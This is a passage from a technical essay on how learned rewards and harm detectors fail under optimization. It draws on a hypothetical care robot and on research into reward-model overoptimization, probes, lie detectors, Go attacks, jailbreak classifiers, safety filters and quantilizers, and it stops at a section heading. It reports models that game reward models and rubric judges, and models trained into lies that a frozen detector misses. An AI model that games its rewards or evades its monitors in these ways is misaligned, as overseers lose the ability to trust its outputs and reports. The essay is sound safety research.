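They optimized against the proxy in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the one with the highest proxy score is selected. This is search at decision time, much like a planner that compares n random plans. In reinforcement learning, training updates the language model's weights to raise the proxy's score.

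For both methods, they measured the distance d between the optimized model and the original as the square root of the KL divergence. The KL divergence is the logarithm of the ratio of an answer's new probability to its old one, averaged over the answers the optimized model gives. If a model used to choose evenly among ten answers and now always gives the same one, that answer is ten times as likely as before, and the KL divergence is ln 10 ≈ 2.3. For best-of-n sampling, the KL divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n, so d is about 1.2 for n = 10 and 2.4 for n = 1,000.

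The fitted curves are

R_bon(d) = d(α_bon − β_bon·d) for best-of-n sampling and

R_RL(d) = d(α_RL − β_RL·ln d) for reinforcement learning.

R is the average gold score of the optimized model's answers, on a scale where the original model's average is 0. The coefficient α sets how fast the gold score improves at first, and β sets how quickly further optimization turns the gain into a loss. Each method has its own α and β, which depend on the proxy.

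With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the best-of-n curve gives these scores:

| Answers compared (n) | Distance d | Gold score R |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 150 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

Under best-of-n sampling, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and reaches zero at about 2.7 times that distance. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that this curve can't be right very close to d = 0, where its slope is infinite. The proxy score keeps rising throughout, so a developer who watched only the proxy would see steady improvement. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000 and tested it up to n = 60,000, where it still predicted the gold score well.

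The optimizer's curse alone can't explain the fall, because independent bell-curve errors would only make the gains smaller than the proxy predicts. Gao and colleagues think the gold score falls mainly because optimization produces answers unlike those the proxy was trained on, and the proxy's score becomes less and less reliable on such answers.

Larger proxies withstood optimization better. With the data and the language model unchanged, α and β changed smoothly with the proxy's size, and β fell as the proxy grew, so the gold score reached a higher peak. More labels also helped once there were more than about 2,000 comparisons. With fewer, proxies of every size did little better than chance. There was weak evidence that two proxies with the same error on held-out comparisons withstand optimization equally well, whatever their size and amount of data.

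Increasing the size of the language model under optimization barely changed the gap between proxy and gold scores. A model with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimization than one with 1.2 billion, since it started from better answers, but its gold score peaked at about the same distance. This is only mildly reassuring about powerful optimizers, because Gao and colleagues compared just two sizes and warn that their models weren't capable enough to manipulate the reward model actively. They advise caution in extrapolating the curves to models that are.

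Replacing the proxy during training helps, and the curve gives an estimate of how much. Suppose developers split a distance d into k equal stages and train a fresh reward model for each. If α and β stay the same and the distances add up, the total gold score is

k · (d/k)(α − β ln(d/k)) = d(α − β ln d + β ln k),

which is βd ln k more than with one reward model. With α = 1 and β = 0.5, a single reward model has lost the whole gain by d = 7.4, while four in succession would reach a score of about 5.1 at the same distance. The formula must fail for very large k, but it shows what a designer gives up by freezing a detector, which fixes k at 1.

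The gold model is itself a network, so the curves show the gap between the proxy and its labels but not the gap between the labels and the truth, which caused the trouble with the robot hand. Overoptimization also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studies methods that train a language model directly on people's preferences, using GPT-4's choice between two answers as the measure of truth. The reinforcement learning curve also fit these methods, with half the error of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence. Correcting for the models' tendency to write longer answers didn't remove the overoptimization and may have made it worse.

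### Reward models and judges that approve nonsense

More recent reward models judge ordinary answers far better than the 2022 proxies did, but optimization can still find inputs that they badly misjudge. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) attacked Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which ranked first on the reward model benchmark RewardBench 2. They used reinforcement learning to find text that the reward model scores highly but any reader would recognize as gibberish. GPT-5's answers to the same 100 prompts served as the standard.

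| Input | Average score | Share scoring above GPT-5's answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5's answers | +17.5 | – |
| Random text | −3.4 | 0% |
| Optimized gibberish, first version | +33.6 | 97.6% |
| Optimized gibberish, second version | +43.8 | 100% |

The random text was as far from normal language as the optimized gibberish, but the reward model rightly gave it a low score. Being out of distribution therefore isn't enough to cause the failure, which comes from adversarial inputs. The search needed only the reward model's scores, not its weights.

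Ordinary training is a milder test than the one Zhang and colleagues ran. It starts from a model that writes sensible answers and usually penalizes large departures from that model, whereas they set this penalty to zero. Their result proves that the errors exist and that an unconstrained search can reach them, but not that normal training would. The same question arose for the robot, which can move its motors but can't repaint the corridor.

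Two studies of more ordinary training found that models exploited learned rewards with readable text. In *ScalePRM* (2025), a language model learned to solve math problems from the scores of a generative reward model, a second language model that writes out its judgment of a solution. In some training runs, the model's answers got perfect reward scores but had near-zero accuracy on test problems with known answers. In other runs, the model exploited the way the reward counted the steps of a solution. However, the paper also reports that a reward model of this kind led to better results on competition math than training with known correct answers.

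The second case comes from *OPD Before RL* (2026), in which a judge graded open-ended answers against a rubric, a list of weighted criteria. During reinforcement learning, the answers increasingly claimed to satisfy the rubric even when they lacked the derivation or explanation it asked for, and the judge could still score them highly. To measure the effect, the researchers had another model, Qwen3-32B, regrade the suspicious answers with instructions to ignore bare claims of correctness. The original judge often gave full marks to every answer to a prompt, so its scores could no longer guide training toward the better ones. In both studies, training changed the model's behavior in ways that earned more approval without improving its performance on the task.

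### Training directly against a probe

A probe can be used in training in several ways, and the choice seems to matter a lot. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) compares two of them. It uses probes that detect harmful answers in Mistral and Llama models, and 1,000 held-out answers from BeaverTails, a labeled safety dataset. In the first method, the probe's harm score is part of the training loss, so the algorithm calculates which change to the activations would lower the score and makes that change. In the second, the probe only scores finished answers, and reinforcement learning makes the better-scoring answers more likely.

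When the probe's output was included in the training loss, the original probe's AUC fell from 0.87 to between 0.58 and 0.64 within 50 updates, and refitting the probe during training didn't prevent this. A new probe trained afterward reached 0.84 to 0.86, so the model still represented harmfulness almost as clearly as before. Attaching the frozen probe at a different layer wouldn't have helped, because probes from the original model lost accuracy from about layer 6 onward, even though the loss was applied at layer 19.

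When the same probe served only as a reward, its AUC stayed between 0.84 and 0.86. The harm direction in one reward-trained Mistral model still rotated by about 50 degrees without hurting the original probe, compared with up to 62 degrees under the loss. Rotation alone therefore can't explain the failed probes, which agrees with what Tsatsos found for ordinary fine-tuning.

The reward also changed behavior, partly in an unwanted way. Models trained on a probe that read a frozen copy of the original network refused 14 to 20 percent of the safe prompts in XSTest, a set of harmless questions that sound alarming, compared with 2 to 10 percent for models with the probe in the loss. For the care robot, the equivalent mistake would be taking a ten-minute detour around a resident who is only stretching.

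*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) gives a more optimistic picture of training against probes for harmfulness and dishonesty. After training, new probes separated harmful from harmless examples nearly as well as probes on the original model. This should reassure developers of language models, who can fit a new probe whenever they like. But a fixed objective module has to keep its old probe, so the relevant figure is how well that probe works after training.

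Putting the probe in the loss doesn't always do so much damage. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (Wehner and Fritz, 2025) used Gemma-3-1B, a small model without safety training. Probes detected toxic answers, and a separate text classifier, RoBERTa, provided the ground truth. In one experiment, the model wrote five answers to each prompt, and preference training taught it to favor the least toxic over the most toxic, as judged by either the classifier or the probes. In the other, the model learned to imitate toxic comments, with or without a probe penalty in the loss.

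| Training | Toxic answers | AUC of the probes used in training | AUC of new probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences, judged by the classifier | 11% | – | 0.77 |
| Preferences, judged by one probe | 14% | 0.98 | 0.93 |
| Preferences, judged by ten probes | 15% | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Toxic comments, no penalty | 38% | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Toxic comments, probe penalty | 35% | 0.94–0.96 | 0.96–0.97 |

Before training, 22 to 23 percent of the answers were toxic. Preference training with probes therefore changed the behavior and left the probes intact. The penalty did little damage to the probes but had little effect on the behavior. Wehner and Fritz ran each experiment once and measured toxicity on 100 prompts, so the difference between 11 and 14 percent is three answers. They suggest that preference training preserves the probes because the model needs the features the probes detect to tell good answers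 from bad ones, but one run per experiment isn't enough to confirm that.

### Detectors that survived as rewards

The largest success is *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026), in which the AI company Goodfire used probes to reduce the false claims of Gemma-3-12B-IT. One pair of probes finds likely false claims in the model's text. The model then decides whether to keep, retract or correct each claim, and a second pair of probes rewards it for good retractions and corrections. Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search supplied the labels for the probes and judged the results.

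The complete system produced 58 percent fewer false claims than the original model. Only 10 of those 58 points come from the trained model making fewer false claims on its own. Another 35 come from inserting corrections while the model is still writing, which leads it to make fewer false claims in the text that follows, and 13 come from the corrections themselves. The trained model made about as many claims per answer as before (63.4 compared with 63.6), so the improvement didn't come simply from making fewer claims.

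After training, the probes that served as rewards worked as well on the trained model's activations as on the original's. During training, they had read the activations of a frozen copy of the original model, so the trained model couldn't raise its reward by changing its own activations. Prasad and colleagues conclude that learning the intended behavior was easier than evading the probe, but concede that training for longer than their 360 steps might change this. Gemini both labeled the probes' data and graded the outcome, so any false claim that Gemini consistently accepts would count as a success in both training and evaluation.

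*Honesty Is a Race* (2026) cites another 2026 result that fits this pattern, in which a probe fitted before training stays largely reliable when its score is used in training, as long as the training algorithm can't compute gradients through the probe. It also describes models whose answers had collapsed into a single verdict after reinforcement learning, though a frozen probe could still read the relevant information inside them. A detector can therefore stay accurate while the model's behavior gets worse, which helps in catching the problem.

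The work on lie detectors shows that a frozen detector on a frozen network can be unsafe even when training uses only its score.

### Lies that a frozen detector misses

Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, trained Llama-3.1-8B on labels influenced by a lie detector. Each of their 65,000 examples has a truthful answer and a deceptive one, meaning one that the preceding context directly contradicts. The detector is a linear probe on the middle layer of the original model. Answers that it flags go to an expensive labeler who recognizes lies, and the rest go to a cheap labeler who finds lies more appealing than the truth. They simulated both labelers with a reward of 2 for a lie that the detector misses, 1 for the truth and −1 for a lie that it catches. Under the formula that Christiano and colleagues used, these rewards make the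 labelers prefer an undetected lie to the truth 73 percent of the time, but a detected lie only 12 percent of the time.

GPT-4o judged whether the trained model's answers were deceptive. In some reinforcement learning runs, more than 85 percent of answers were deceptive and evaded the detector. Other runs produced honest models. The outcome depended on how many lies the detector caught, how strongly the training held the model close to its starting point, and how much the model could explore. A form of preference training that learns only from existing answers, and so explores little, kept deception under 25 percent at realistic levels of detector accuracy.

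The detector in these runs read the activations of the original model, not the one being trained, so altered activations can't explain the evasion. Instead, the text changed until it consisted mostly of lies that the detector misses. This experiment is the closest to a harm detector in an immutable module, because training changed neither the detector nor the network it read. The trained model still ended up with the behavior that the detector was supposed to prevent.

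Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, repeated the experiment with Llama models of 1 billion to 405 billion parameters and Qwen models of up to 32 billion. They set the detector to catch 99 percent of lies and held the KL divergence near 0.15, which is a short distance from the starting model. Undetected lies then made up 34 percent of the answers from the smallest Llama model and 14 percent of those from the largest. (They measured this at a separate, fixed detector setting, so the 99 percent and the 14 percent aren't directly comparable.)

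The improvement with size is reassuring, given the worry that stronger models will be better at evasion, but its cause limits how far the result extends. At lower detector settings, larger reward models preferred undetected lies more strongly, which increased the incentive to deceive. The larger models still ended up more honest, mainly because they were more honest before reinforcement learning and the KL limit kept them close to that starting point. Training that moves a model further might lose this protection.

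The detector was also less reliable on unfamiliar data. When it had learned from other models' answers but training used the 8-billion-parameter model's own, it flagged more than half of the truthful answers at the strictest settings. Rejecting every flagged answer worked about as well as sending it for review, and avoided the need for the expensive labeler. With this method, the rate of undetected lies was 10 to 20 percent when the detector caught at least 90 percent of lies.

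Training probably succeeded with false claims and failed with lies largely because of what else it rewarded. Prasad and colleagues multiplied the probe's score by ratings for clarity and relevance, and neither rating favors a false correction over a true one. In the experiments with lies, the labels favored a lie over the truth unless the detector caught it, so each missed lie earned more than honesty could. The care robot's formula works the same way, because pushing past the woman scores better by the two minutes it saves whenever the detector misses her fall. Training on this formula therefore rewards a policy for finding pushes that the detector misses, even though the detector never changes.

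## Ways to make a detector hold up under search

A detector's mistakes do little damage until something searches for them. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the nonprofit FAR.AI, considers what makes such a search likely. It examines schemes in which developers use one model, the helper, to train or check another, the main system. It rates each scheme by the main system's ability and incentive to exploit the helper's errors, based on the researchers' judgment rather than measurements. Training against a learned reward model rates among the worst, with medium ability and high incentive, because training directly raises the score the helper gives. Imitating human demonstrations has a low to medium risk rating, since the main system gains little by fooling the helper. Tools that only audit a system have the same rating, because the system can hardly practice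 against them.

The care robot's planner would rate badly on both incentive and ability to fool the detector. It has an incentive whenever a harmful shortcut saves time. Its ability is high because LeCun's design lets it calculate how each planned action changes the detector's output, which is about as much access as an attacker can have. None of the schemes FAR.AI rated combined high ability with high incentive.

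One response is to take away the planner's access to a detector. FAR.AI recommends that the main system shouldn't be able to query a helper unless training requires it, and that developers use several helpers of different kinds. For the care robot, this could mean adding a second harm detector, outside the objective, that checks only the finished plan. But developers tend to adjust a system that fails a check and try again, which gives it more attempts. A robot could also get more attempts by replanning after a veto. Suppose the second detector misses 1 in 100 of the pushes that fooled the detector in the objective, and that its misses are independent. If the robot stops and calls a nurse after a veto, 1 in 100 of these pushes gets through. If the planner instead tries again after each veto, and proposes 100 such pushes, the chance that at least one gets through is 63 percent.

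The detector in the objective is still as weak as before. FAR.AI's researchers expected that strengthening it would be very hard. They thought a method for building a robust injury classifier could probably be adapted to many other robustness problems, which researchers have been trying to solve for years.

### Training on the worst cases

Ordinary training lowers a detector's average error on recorded examples. Adversarial training changes each example, within set limits, in whatever way raises the error most, and then trains the detector on the changed version. In symbols, it looks for the weights θ that minimize the average of

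max L(θ, x + δ, y), with every entry of δ between −ε and ε,

where L is the error on an example x with label y, δ is the change, and ε is the largest change allowed to any one input. For the harm detector, a program would take a recording of a fall, search for the small change that lowers h the most, and train the detector to report a fall anyway.

In the linear detector with 10,000 weights of 0.01 or −0.01, changes of 0.1 per input could lower the logit by 10, which is 0.1 times the sum of the weights' sizes. Adversarial training therefore favors detectors with a smaller sum. A detector that uses only 500 inputs, with weights of 0.04 or −0.04, has a sum of 20 instead of 100, so the same changes lower its logit by at most 2, and a fall with a logit of 5 still has an h of at least 0.95. But falls have to show up strongly in those 500 inputs, whereas the original detector could add up thousands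 of faint clues. Without the faint clues, a detector is usually somewhat less accurate on ordinary images.

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) measured that loss for 186 adversarially trained image classifiers from RobustBench, a public leaderboard. Robust accuracy is the share of test images a model still classifies correctly when a standard set of four attacks may alter them. The table compares the most robust model on each test with the best ordinary model.

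| Test | Allowed change per pixel | Robust accuracy | Accuracy on unaltered images | Best ordinary model, unaltered images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 categories) | 8/255 | 75.3% | 93.6% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 categories) | 8/255 | 44.8% | 75.1% | 96.1% |
| ImageNet (1,000 categories) | 4/255 | 62.1% | 78.8% | 91.0% |

Some of the gap to the best ordinary model comes from differences in design. When Bunzel compared ImageNet models of the same design, adversarial training still lowered accuracy by 8.5 percentage points on average. The newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024, so a current attempt might do better. A harm detector also chooses between only two answers, which should be easier than choosing among a thousand. But an attacker could make the best ImageNet model misclassify 38 images in 100 with changes that few people would notice. If the care robot's detector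 lost accuracy on ordinary scenes, the robot would also take more needless detours, since a false reading of 0.3 in a clear corridor counts as three minutes of delay.

The protection shrinks quickly as the allowed change grows. In *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025), a small network on CIFAR-10 had a robust accuracy of 47 percent for changes of up to 8/255, 22 percent for 16/255 and 11 percent for 32/255, compared with 10 percent for random guessing.

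Adversarial training with a limit of 8/255 protects a detector against changes to recorded images of up to about 3 percent of each pixel's brightness range. An image of a woman falling in a foil rescue blanket differs from one of a woman falling in a cardigan by far more than that in thousands of pixels, so resistance to small changes is little evidence that the detector will recognize the fall in the blanket. FAR.AI noted in 2023 that, outside toy problems, no effective defense existed against attackers who can change an input however they like. The robot's planner is closer to that kind of attacker, because it can change the whole scene by moving. A more relevant kind of adversarial training would let an attacker choose plans instead of pixels, and researchers have tried something similar with game-playing programs.

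### Defended Go programs

KataGo, the strongest open-source program for the board game Go, plays far better than any person. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) introduced a program trained only to beat it. The attacker gets KataGo to form a ring-shaped group of stones and then captures the ring, a threat KataGo doesn't detect until it is too late. A Go expert who co-wrote the paper learned to do this without a computer's help and beat several superhuman programs.

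Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested three defenses in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). They chose Go partly because it seemed an easy case for defense. The programs are superhuman, an attacker can only make legal moves, and even beginners can learn to defend against the ring.

KataGo's developers had already added positions from the attack to its training, after which the original attacker won no games. Tseng and colleagues then trained that attacker further against the defended program, and its win rate rose to 92 percent. This took 8 percent of the compute that the defense had used. They also found a new attack, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no reason. This attack won 91 percent of games when KataGo examined 512 positions per move, well above the number KataGo needs for superhuman play.

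The researchers then ran nine rounds in which an attacker looked for weaknesses and KataGo trained against it. In each round, KataGo learned to beat the latest attacker in more than 95 percent of games. But a new attacker, trained separately with less than 5 percent of the compute used to train the defended KataGo, won 81 percent of games at 512 positions searched per move.

For the third defense, Tseng and colleagues replaced KataGo's neural network with a different type, a vision transformer, and trained it from scratch on games against itself. It lost 78 percent of games to an attacker trained against it.

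In almost all of these cases, the new attack was another version of the ring. The differences between versions are subtle to a person, but KataGo's defense against one version didn't reliably work against the next. A harm detector trained on pushes from the left could fail in the same way, recognizing every push at the speed it was trained on but missing one at half that speed.

The care robot's case differs from the Go case. The Go attackers trained for hundreds of days of computing time, while a planner at a doorway has perhaps a second. The defended Go program could also protect itself by searching more. One attacker won 81 percent of games when the program searched 512 positions per move, but 4 percent when it searched 4,096. The robot doesn't have this defense, because in LeCun's design the search is what finds the detector's errors.

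### Classifiers that guard language models

The most heavily tested harm detectors in everyday use are classifiers that block dangerous requests to language models. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes a system Anthropic built to stop its Claude models from helping people make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. One classifier reads the user's prompt, and another reads the answer as the model writes it. Both learned from examples that a language model wrote using a list of permitted and forbidden topics.

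Outside testers spent an estimated 3,000 hours attacking an early version of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers. None found a universal jailbreak, meaning one method that gets detailed answers to most forbidden questions, but that version refused too many harmless requests. A later version cut the success rate of 10,000 machine-written attacks from 86 to 4.4 percent. It raised the refusal rate on ordinary requests by 0.38 percentage points and increased computation by 23.7 percent. Anthropic then invited the public to attack it in February 2025, and four of the 339 participants got past all eight test questions within about a week. *Constitutional Classifiers++*, published in 2026, adds linear probes on the model's activations. The new system refused only 0.05 percent of ordinary requests, and in 1,700 hours of testing no attack got answers to all eight questions in as much detail as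 an unguarded model would give.

These results show that a learned harm detector can withstand thousands of hours of determined human attacks, which the image tests and the Go results might lead one to doubt. But the classifiers have an easier task than the robot's detector. The forbidden topics are narrower than "harm to a human." The attackers are people typing into a text box, without access to the classifiers' weights. And the language model's training doesn't reward it for getting past the classifiers. The closest equivalent in the care robot is the second detector, which checks finished plans, rather than the detector inside the objective.

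### Distrusting unfamiliar states

Another approach is to trust the detector less where it is likely to be wrong. A simple way is to train several detectors, called an ensemble, each from a different random start. They tend to agree on familiar scenes, where the recordings determine the answer, and to differ on others. A conservative score then uses the highest reading. If three detectors read a push at 0.05, 0.30 and 0.55, the score uses 0.55, and pushing past gets a total penalty of 1 + 5.5 = 6.5, more than the 3.2 for the long way round. With only the detector that reads 0.05, the total penalty for the push would have been 1.5.

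An ensemble helps only as far as its members make different mistakes. If three detectors each miss 1 push in 10,000 and their misses are independent, all three miss the same push once in a trillion. If they share one in ten of their misses, all three miss about 1 push in 100,000, and a planner that compares 100,000 independent pushes has a 63 percent chance of finding at least one that they all miss. Shared mistakes are common. The vision transformer that Tseng and colleagues trained had never learned from KataGo's games, but the original attacker still won 2.5 percent of games against it without further practice, even though amateurs can beat that attacker. FAR.AI adds that an attacker could combine changes aimed at different members of an ensemble. Detectors that learned from the same recordings, with labels from the same people, would also share the labelers' mistakes, so all three would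 report no harm if the camera angle hid a resident's trapped fingers.

Robotics researchers have built doubt into systems called latent safety filters, in which a learned failure detector limits what a planner may do. The failure detector reads the world model's latent state z and outputs a number ℓ, which is positive for safe states and negative for failures. For the care robot, ℓ = 0.5 − h would do. Another network learns a safety value V that takes account of what can still happen:

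V(z) = min{ℓ(z), max V(z′)},

where z′ is the state that the world model predicts after an action, and the maximum is over all actions. (The version used in training also includes a discount factor.) V is the worst reading along the best path still open to the robot. Suppose the robot is rolling fast toward the woman with the walking frame. She isn't hurt yet, so ℓ = 0.4, but even if the robot brakes, it will hit her, with a reading of −0.3. Then V = −0.3, although nothing has happened. The filter checks V for the state that each proposed action would lead to. If V is comfortably above zero, the action goes ahead. Otherwise, a fallback policy, trained to keep V as high as possible, takes over.

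The filter therefore detects danger earlier than a detector that scores one state at a time, but it depends on the same world model. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) shows how this dependence can cause failures, using a simulated car. The training data never included the car entering a certain forbidden area. When the world model predicted what would happen if the car drove into it, the next predicted frame put the car somewhere safe. A filter trained on such predictions learns to treat the area as harmless. The fallback policy makes this worse because it chooses the action with the highest safety value, so it tends to pick actions whose safety the model overestimates.

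Their version, UNISafe, also treats ignorance as a failure. Several small networks each predict the next latent state as a bell curve, and UNISafe measures how much the curves differ from one another. If a resident might step left or right, all the networks can predict the same wide curve, which means that the outcome is random but the networks understand it. If their curves are narrow but far apart, the networks don't know what will happen. With u for this disagreement, the new reading is

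min{ℓ(z), κ(ε − u)},

where κ is a positive constant and ε is a threshold. With κ = 1 and ε = 1, a push with h = 0.1 and u = 1.3 gets min(0.4, −0.3) = −0.3, so the filter blocks it even though the harm detector missed it. The researchers set ε with held-out recordings so that familiar movements rarely exceed it. This limits false alarms but guarantees nothing about how many dangerous movements the filter catches.

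They tested the filter on a simulated robot arm that had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three without the top block falling off. Each method had 1,000 attempts.

| Method | Succeeded | Failed | Didn't finish | Actions overridden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Conservative score (COMBO) | 47% | 41% | 12% | 55% |
| Conservative score (CQL) | 63% | 33% | 4% | 2% |
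| Plain latent safety filter | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |
| UNISafe, disagreement mixed with randomness | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |

CQL and COMBO train the value estimate to be pessimistic about actions that are rare in the data, without measuring uncertainty, and both did worse than the plain filter. UNISafe halved the failures of the unfiltered robot, but its failure rate of one in five would be unacceptable around people. The filter could presumably do better with more data, and the researchers don't claim to guarantee safety. They also assume that the robot starts in a familiar, safe state and that nothing disturbs it, but residents would disturb it throughout the day.

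*When World Models Lie* (2026) presents a filter that adjusts its caution while the robot works. It compares each predicted latent state with the one inferred from the next observation, uses the errors to estimate how far off the current prediction might be, and takes the lowest safety value in that range. A care robot with this filter would slow down if its predictions kept failing, for example because staff had rearranged the furniture.

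Neither filter helps when the prediction is right and familiar but the harm detector is wrong, and the round-trip check leaves the same gap. If the world model has seen many falls in doorways, its small networks agree that the woman will fall, so u is low. If the detector outputs 0.1, the push gets through. An ensemble of harm detectors might catch this, so a designer would want both kinds of ensemble.

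### The price of staying with the familiar

In *LeCun’s “A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Byrnes warns that a penalty on unfamiliar plans could severely limit an AI's ability to learn, make new connections and do research. He expects developers to relax the penalty until the AI does useful work, and he thinks it's unclear whether the remaining caution would keep people safe.

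In the robot arm experiment, the arm left 28 percent of its tasks unfinished with the cruder measure of uncertainty, and a customer would probably press developers for a looser threshold. But loosening the threshold slightly can remove much of the protection. In the simulated car test, the filter recognized 95 percent of unsafe states with a calibrated threshold, but only 43 percent when the researchers loosened it by 0.3. The share of safe states that the filter allowed rose only from 93 to 98 percent.

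The penalty on uncertainty also hinders learning. Suppose the care home buys a new kind of patient hoist. The robot's networks make conflicting predictions about what happens near it, so the robot keeps away, collects no recordings of it, and finds it just as unfamiliar a year later. LeCun's design also includes a curiosity drive, which rewards the robot for exploring the situations that the penalty steers it away from. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy suggest using the same uncertainty measure as a reward for exploring when a robot gathers training data. The penalty and the reward can coexist if the robot explores in a simulator or with a nurse at the controls. A delivery robot can wait for those opportunities, but a system built to invent new medicines can't, since every useful result it produces is unfamiliar. Byrnes's objection is strongest for that kind of system.

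### Limiting the search

A designer can also leave the detector as it is and search less hard for high-scoring plans. Jessica Taylor proposed a precise version of this, called a quantilizer, in a 2016 paper of that name. A quantilizer starts from a base distribution, which assigns a probability to each plan in a range, such as the trips nurses have made while driving the robot by remote control. It ranks the plans by score, keeps the best 1 percent and picks one of those at random, in proportion to its base probability.

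The plans it keeps had a total probability of 1 percent, and now they have 100 percent, so each becomes 100 times as likely as before. All other plans drop to zero. For any kind of mishap, then,

expected cost under the quantilizer ≤ 100 × expected cost under the base behavior.

With a fraction q instead of 1 percent, the factor is 1/q. The bound holds however the scores went wrong, and it also covers mishaps that no detector measures, such as a wrong pill or trapped fingers.

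If nurses driving the robot injure somebody once in a million trips, a 1 percent quantilizer causes an injury at most once in 10,000 trips. At 50 trips a day, the nurses would injure somebody about once in 55 years, and the quantilizer at most once in 200 days. It reaches that rate only if every harmful trip ranks in the top 1 percent, which a working harm detector makes unlikely. If the detector misses 1 in 100 of the harmful trips that nurses make, and the ones it catches score too low to make the top 1 percent, the quantilizer causes at most one injury in a million trips, the same rate as the nurses. The detector's error rate on ordinary trips is the relevant one here, because nothing has searched for trips that fool it.

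The guarantee is useful only if harm is rare under the base distribution. If the base consists of random motor commands, as in the first round of many planners, harmful trips may be so common that a hundredfold limit rules out nothing. The limit also holds only if the quantilizer chooses a whole trip at once. A robot that picks from the top 1 percent at three separate points could, in the worst case, make a mishap 100³, or a million, times as likely. LeCun's planner chooses again after every movement or two, so it would need a different arrangement.

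Drawing 100 plans from the base distribution and taking the best has the same upper limit, because a harmful plan can be chosen only if it is among the 100 draws. FAR.AI notes that best-of-n sampling improves language models about as much as reinforcement learning does and keeps them closer to their original behavior, but takes too much computation when n is large. The researchers suggest training a model to imitate the chosen answers, which would be faster, but the limit would then hold only as far as the imitation is exact.

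The usual way to keep a language model close to its original behavior is a penalty on the KL divergence, which was also what kept many of the models honest in the experiments with lie detectors. It gives a weaker guarantee than a quantilizer, because it limits an average. If training raises the probability of one kind of mishap from p to r and scales everything else to match, the KL divergence is

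r ln(r/p) + (1 − r) ln((1 − r)/(1 − p)).

For p = one in a million and r = 1.7 percent, the KL divergence is about 0.15. A robot with a KL limit of 0.15 per trip could therefore go from one injury in a million trips to one in 60 without breaking the limit. Training would raise the injury rate only if the injuries scored well, as a push does when the detector misses it.

Every version of limited search excludes the plans that nobody would think of, so Byrnes's objection applies here too. For a robot that carries medicine down a corridor, nurses' habits are a good enough source of plans, though the robot would arrive a little later than it would with the fastest safe plan.

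### Retraining on the errors that turn up

When a search finds a plan that fools the detector, engineers can label that plan correctly, add it to the training data and retrain the detector. Each repair produces a new objective, so this gives up some of the protection of an immutable module. The engineers also need to find the errors without hurting anybody. In a simulator, the planner can look for pushes with a low h while the simulator records, independently of the detector, whether the simulated woman fell. This should work for falls and collisions, but it works much less well for fear or humiliation, which no simulator can measure.

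Byrnes doubts that developers can simply patch a detector once they have an example that fools it. The Go results partly support his doubt. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any one attack took little compute, but that a new attack could always follow. Over nine rounds, finding attacks took 18 times as much compute as learning to resist them. They conclude that attackers have the advantage, though they think a large enough collection of attacks might eventually make a Go program fully robust, and they recommend work on finding attacks faster.

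The repairs helped. The original attacker beat the undefended KataGo in 97 percent of games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move. Against the program that had gone through nine rounds, the new attacker stopped improving at 4 percent with the same amount of search. The last attacker from the nine rounds, which had trained for much longer, still won 42 percent of games when KataGo examined 65,536 positions per move. Repeated repair seems to make attacks harder to find without ruling them out, which might be enough when a planner has only a second to search.

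A care home would want to know when engineers can stop repairing the detector. If the planner searches 30,000 independent simulated doorways and never finds a push that the detector misses, the engineers can be 95 percent confident that it would find one in fewer than 1 in 10,000 such doorways. This result applies only to doorways like the simulated ones and to the planner they tested, so they would need a new test if a faster processor let the planner search longer. They should also test with a searcher that wasn't used in the repairs, because KataGo beat every attacker it had trained against but lost to a new one.

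A robot that learns by practice needs a further step, since it may have made a habit of pushing past people while the detector was faulty. FAR.AI suggests resetting the main system to an earlier copy from time to time and retraining it with the current helper system, which here is the detector. The detector then doesn't have to catch every new trick the first time, as long as the same trick doesn't keep working. If the retrained robot waits at a doorway where the old one pushed through, the engineers also know where to look for an error the old one exploited.

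Some errors matter less than others. In an example from FAR.AI, a few stickers on road signs can trick a self-driving car into circling the block, because its reward model gives circling 3 points and arriving 1. If the model subtracts 10 points for a crash, the car wastes time but doesn't hurt anyone. The care robot's engineers could likewise accept a detector that sometimes mistakes a yawn for a cry of pain, and spend their time on the errors that would let a broken hip go unnoticed.

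## Whether an agent should optimize a detector's output at all

Most of these remedies let the agent search for plans with a low harm reading, and are meant to make the detector harder to fool. Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, argued in several posts in late 2022 that designers shouldn't build agents that search for a good rating at all. He called this design grader optimization. A grader is any procedure that rates plans, and a grader optimizer is an agent whose main or only aim is a high rating. The care robot's grader is the formula C = delay + 10h, where the lowest cost is the best rating.

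### Turner's argument

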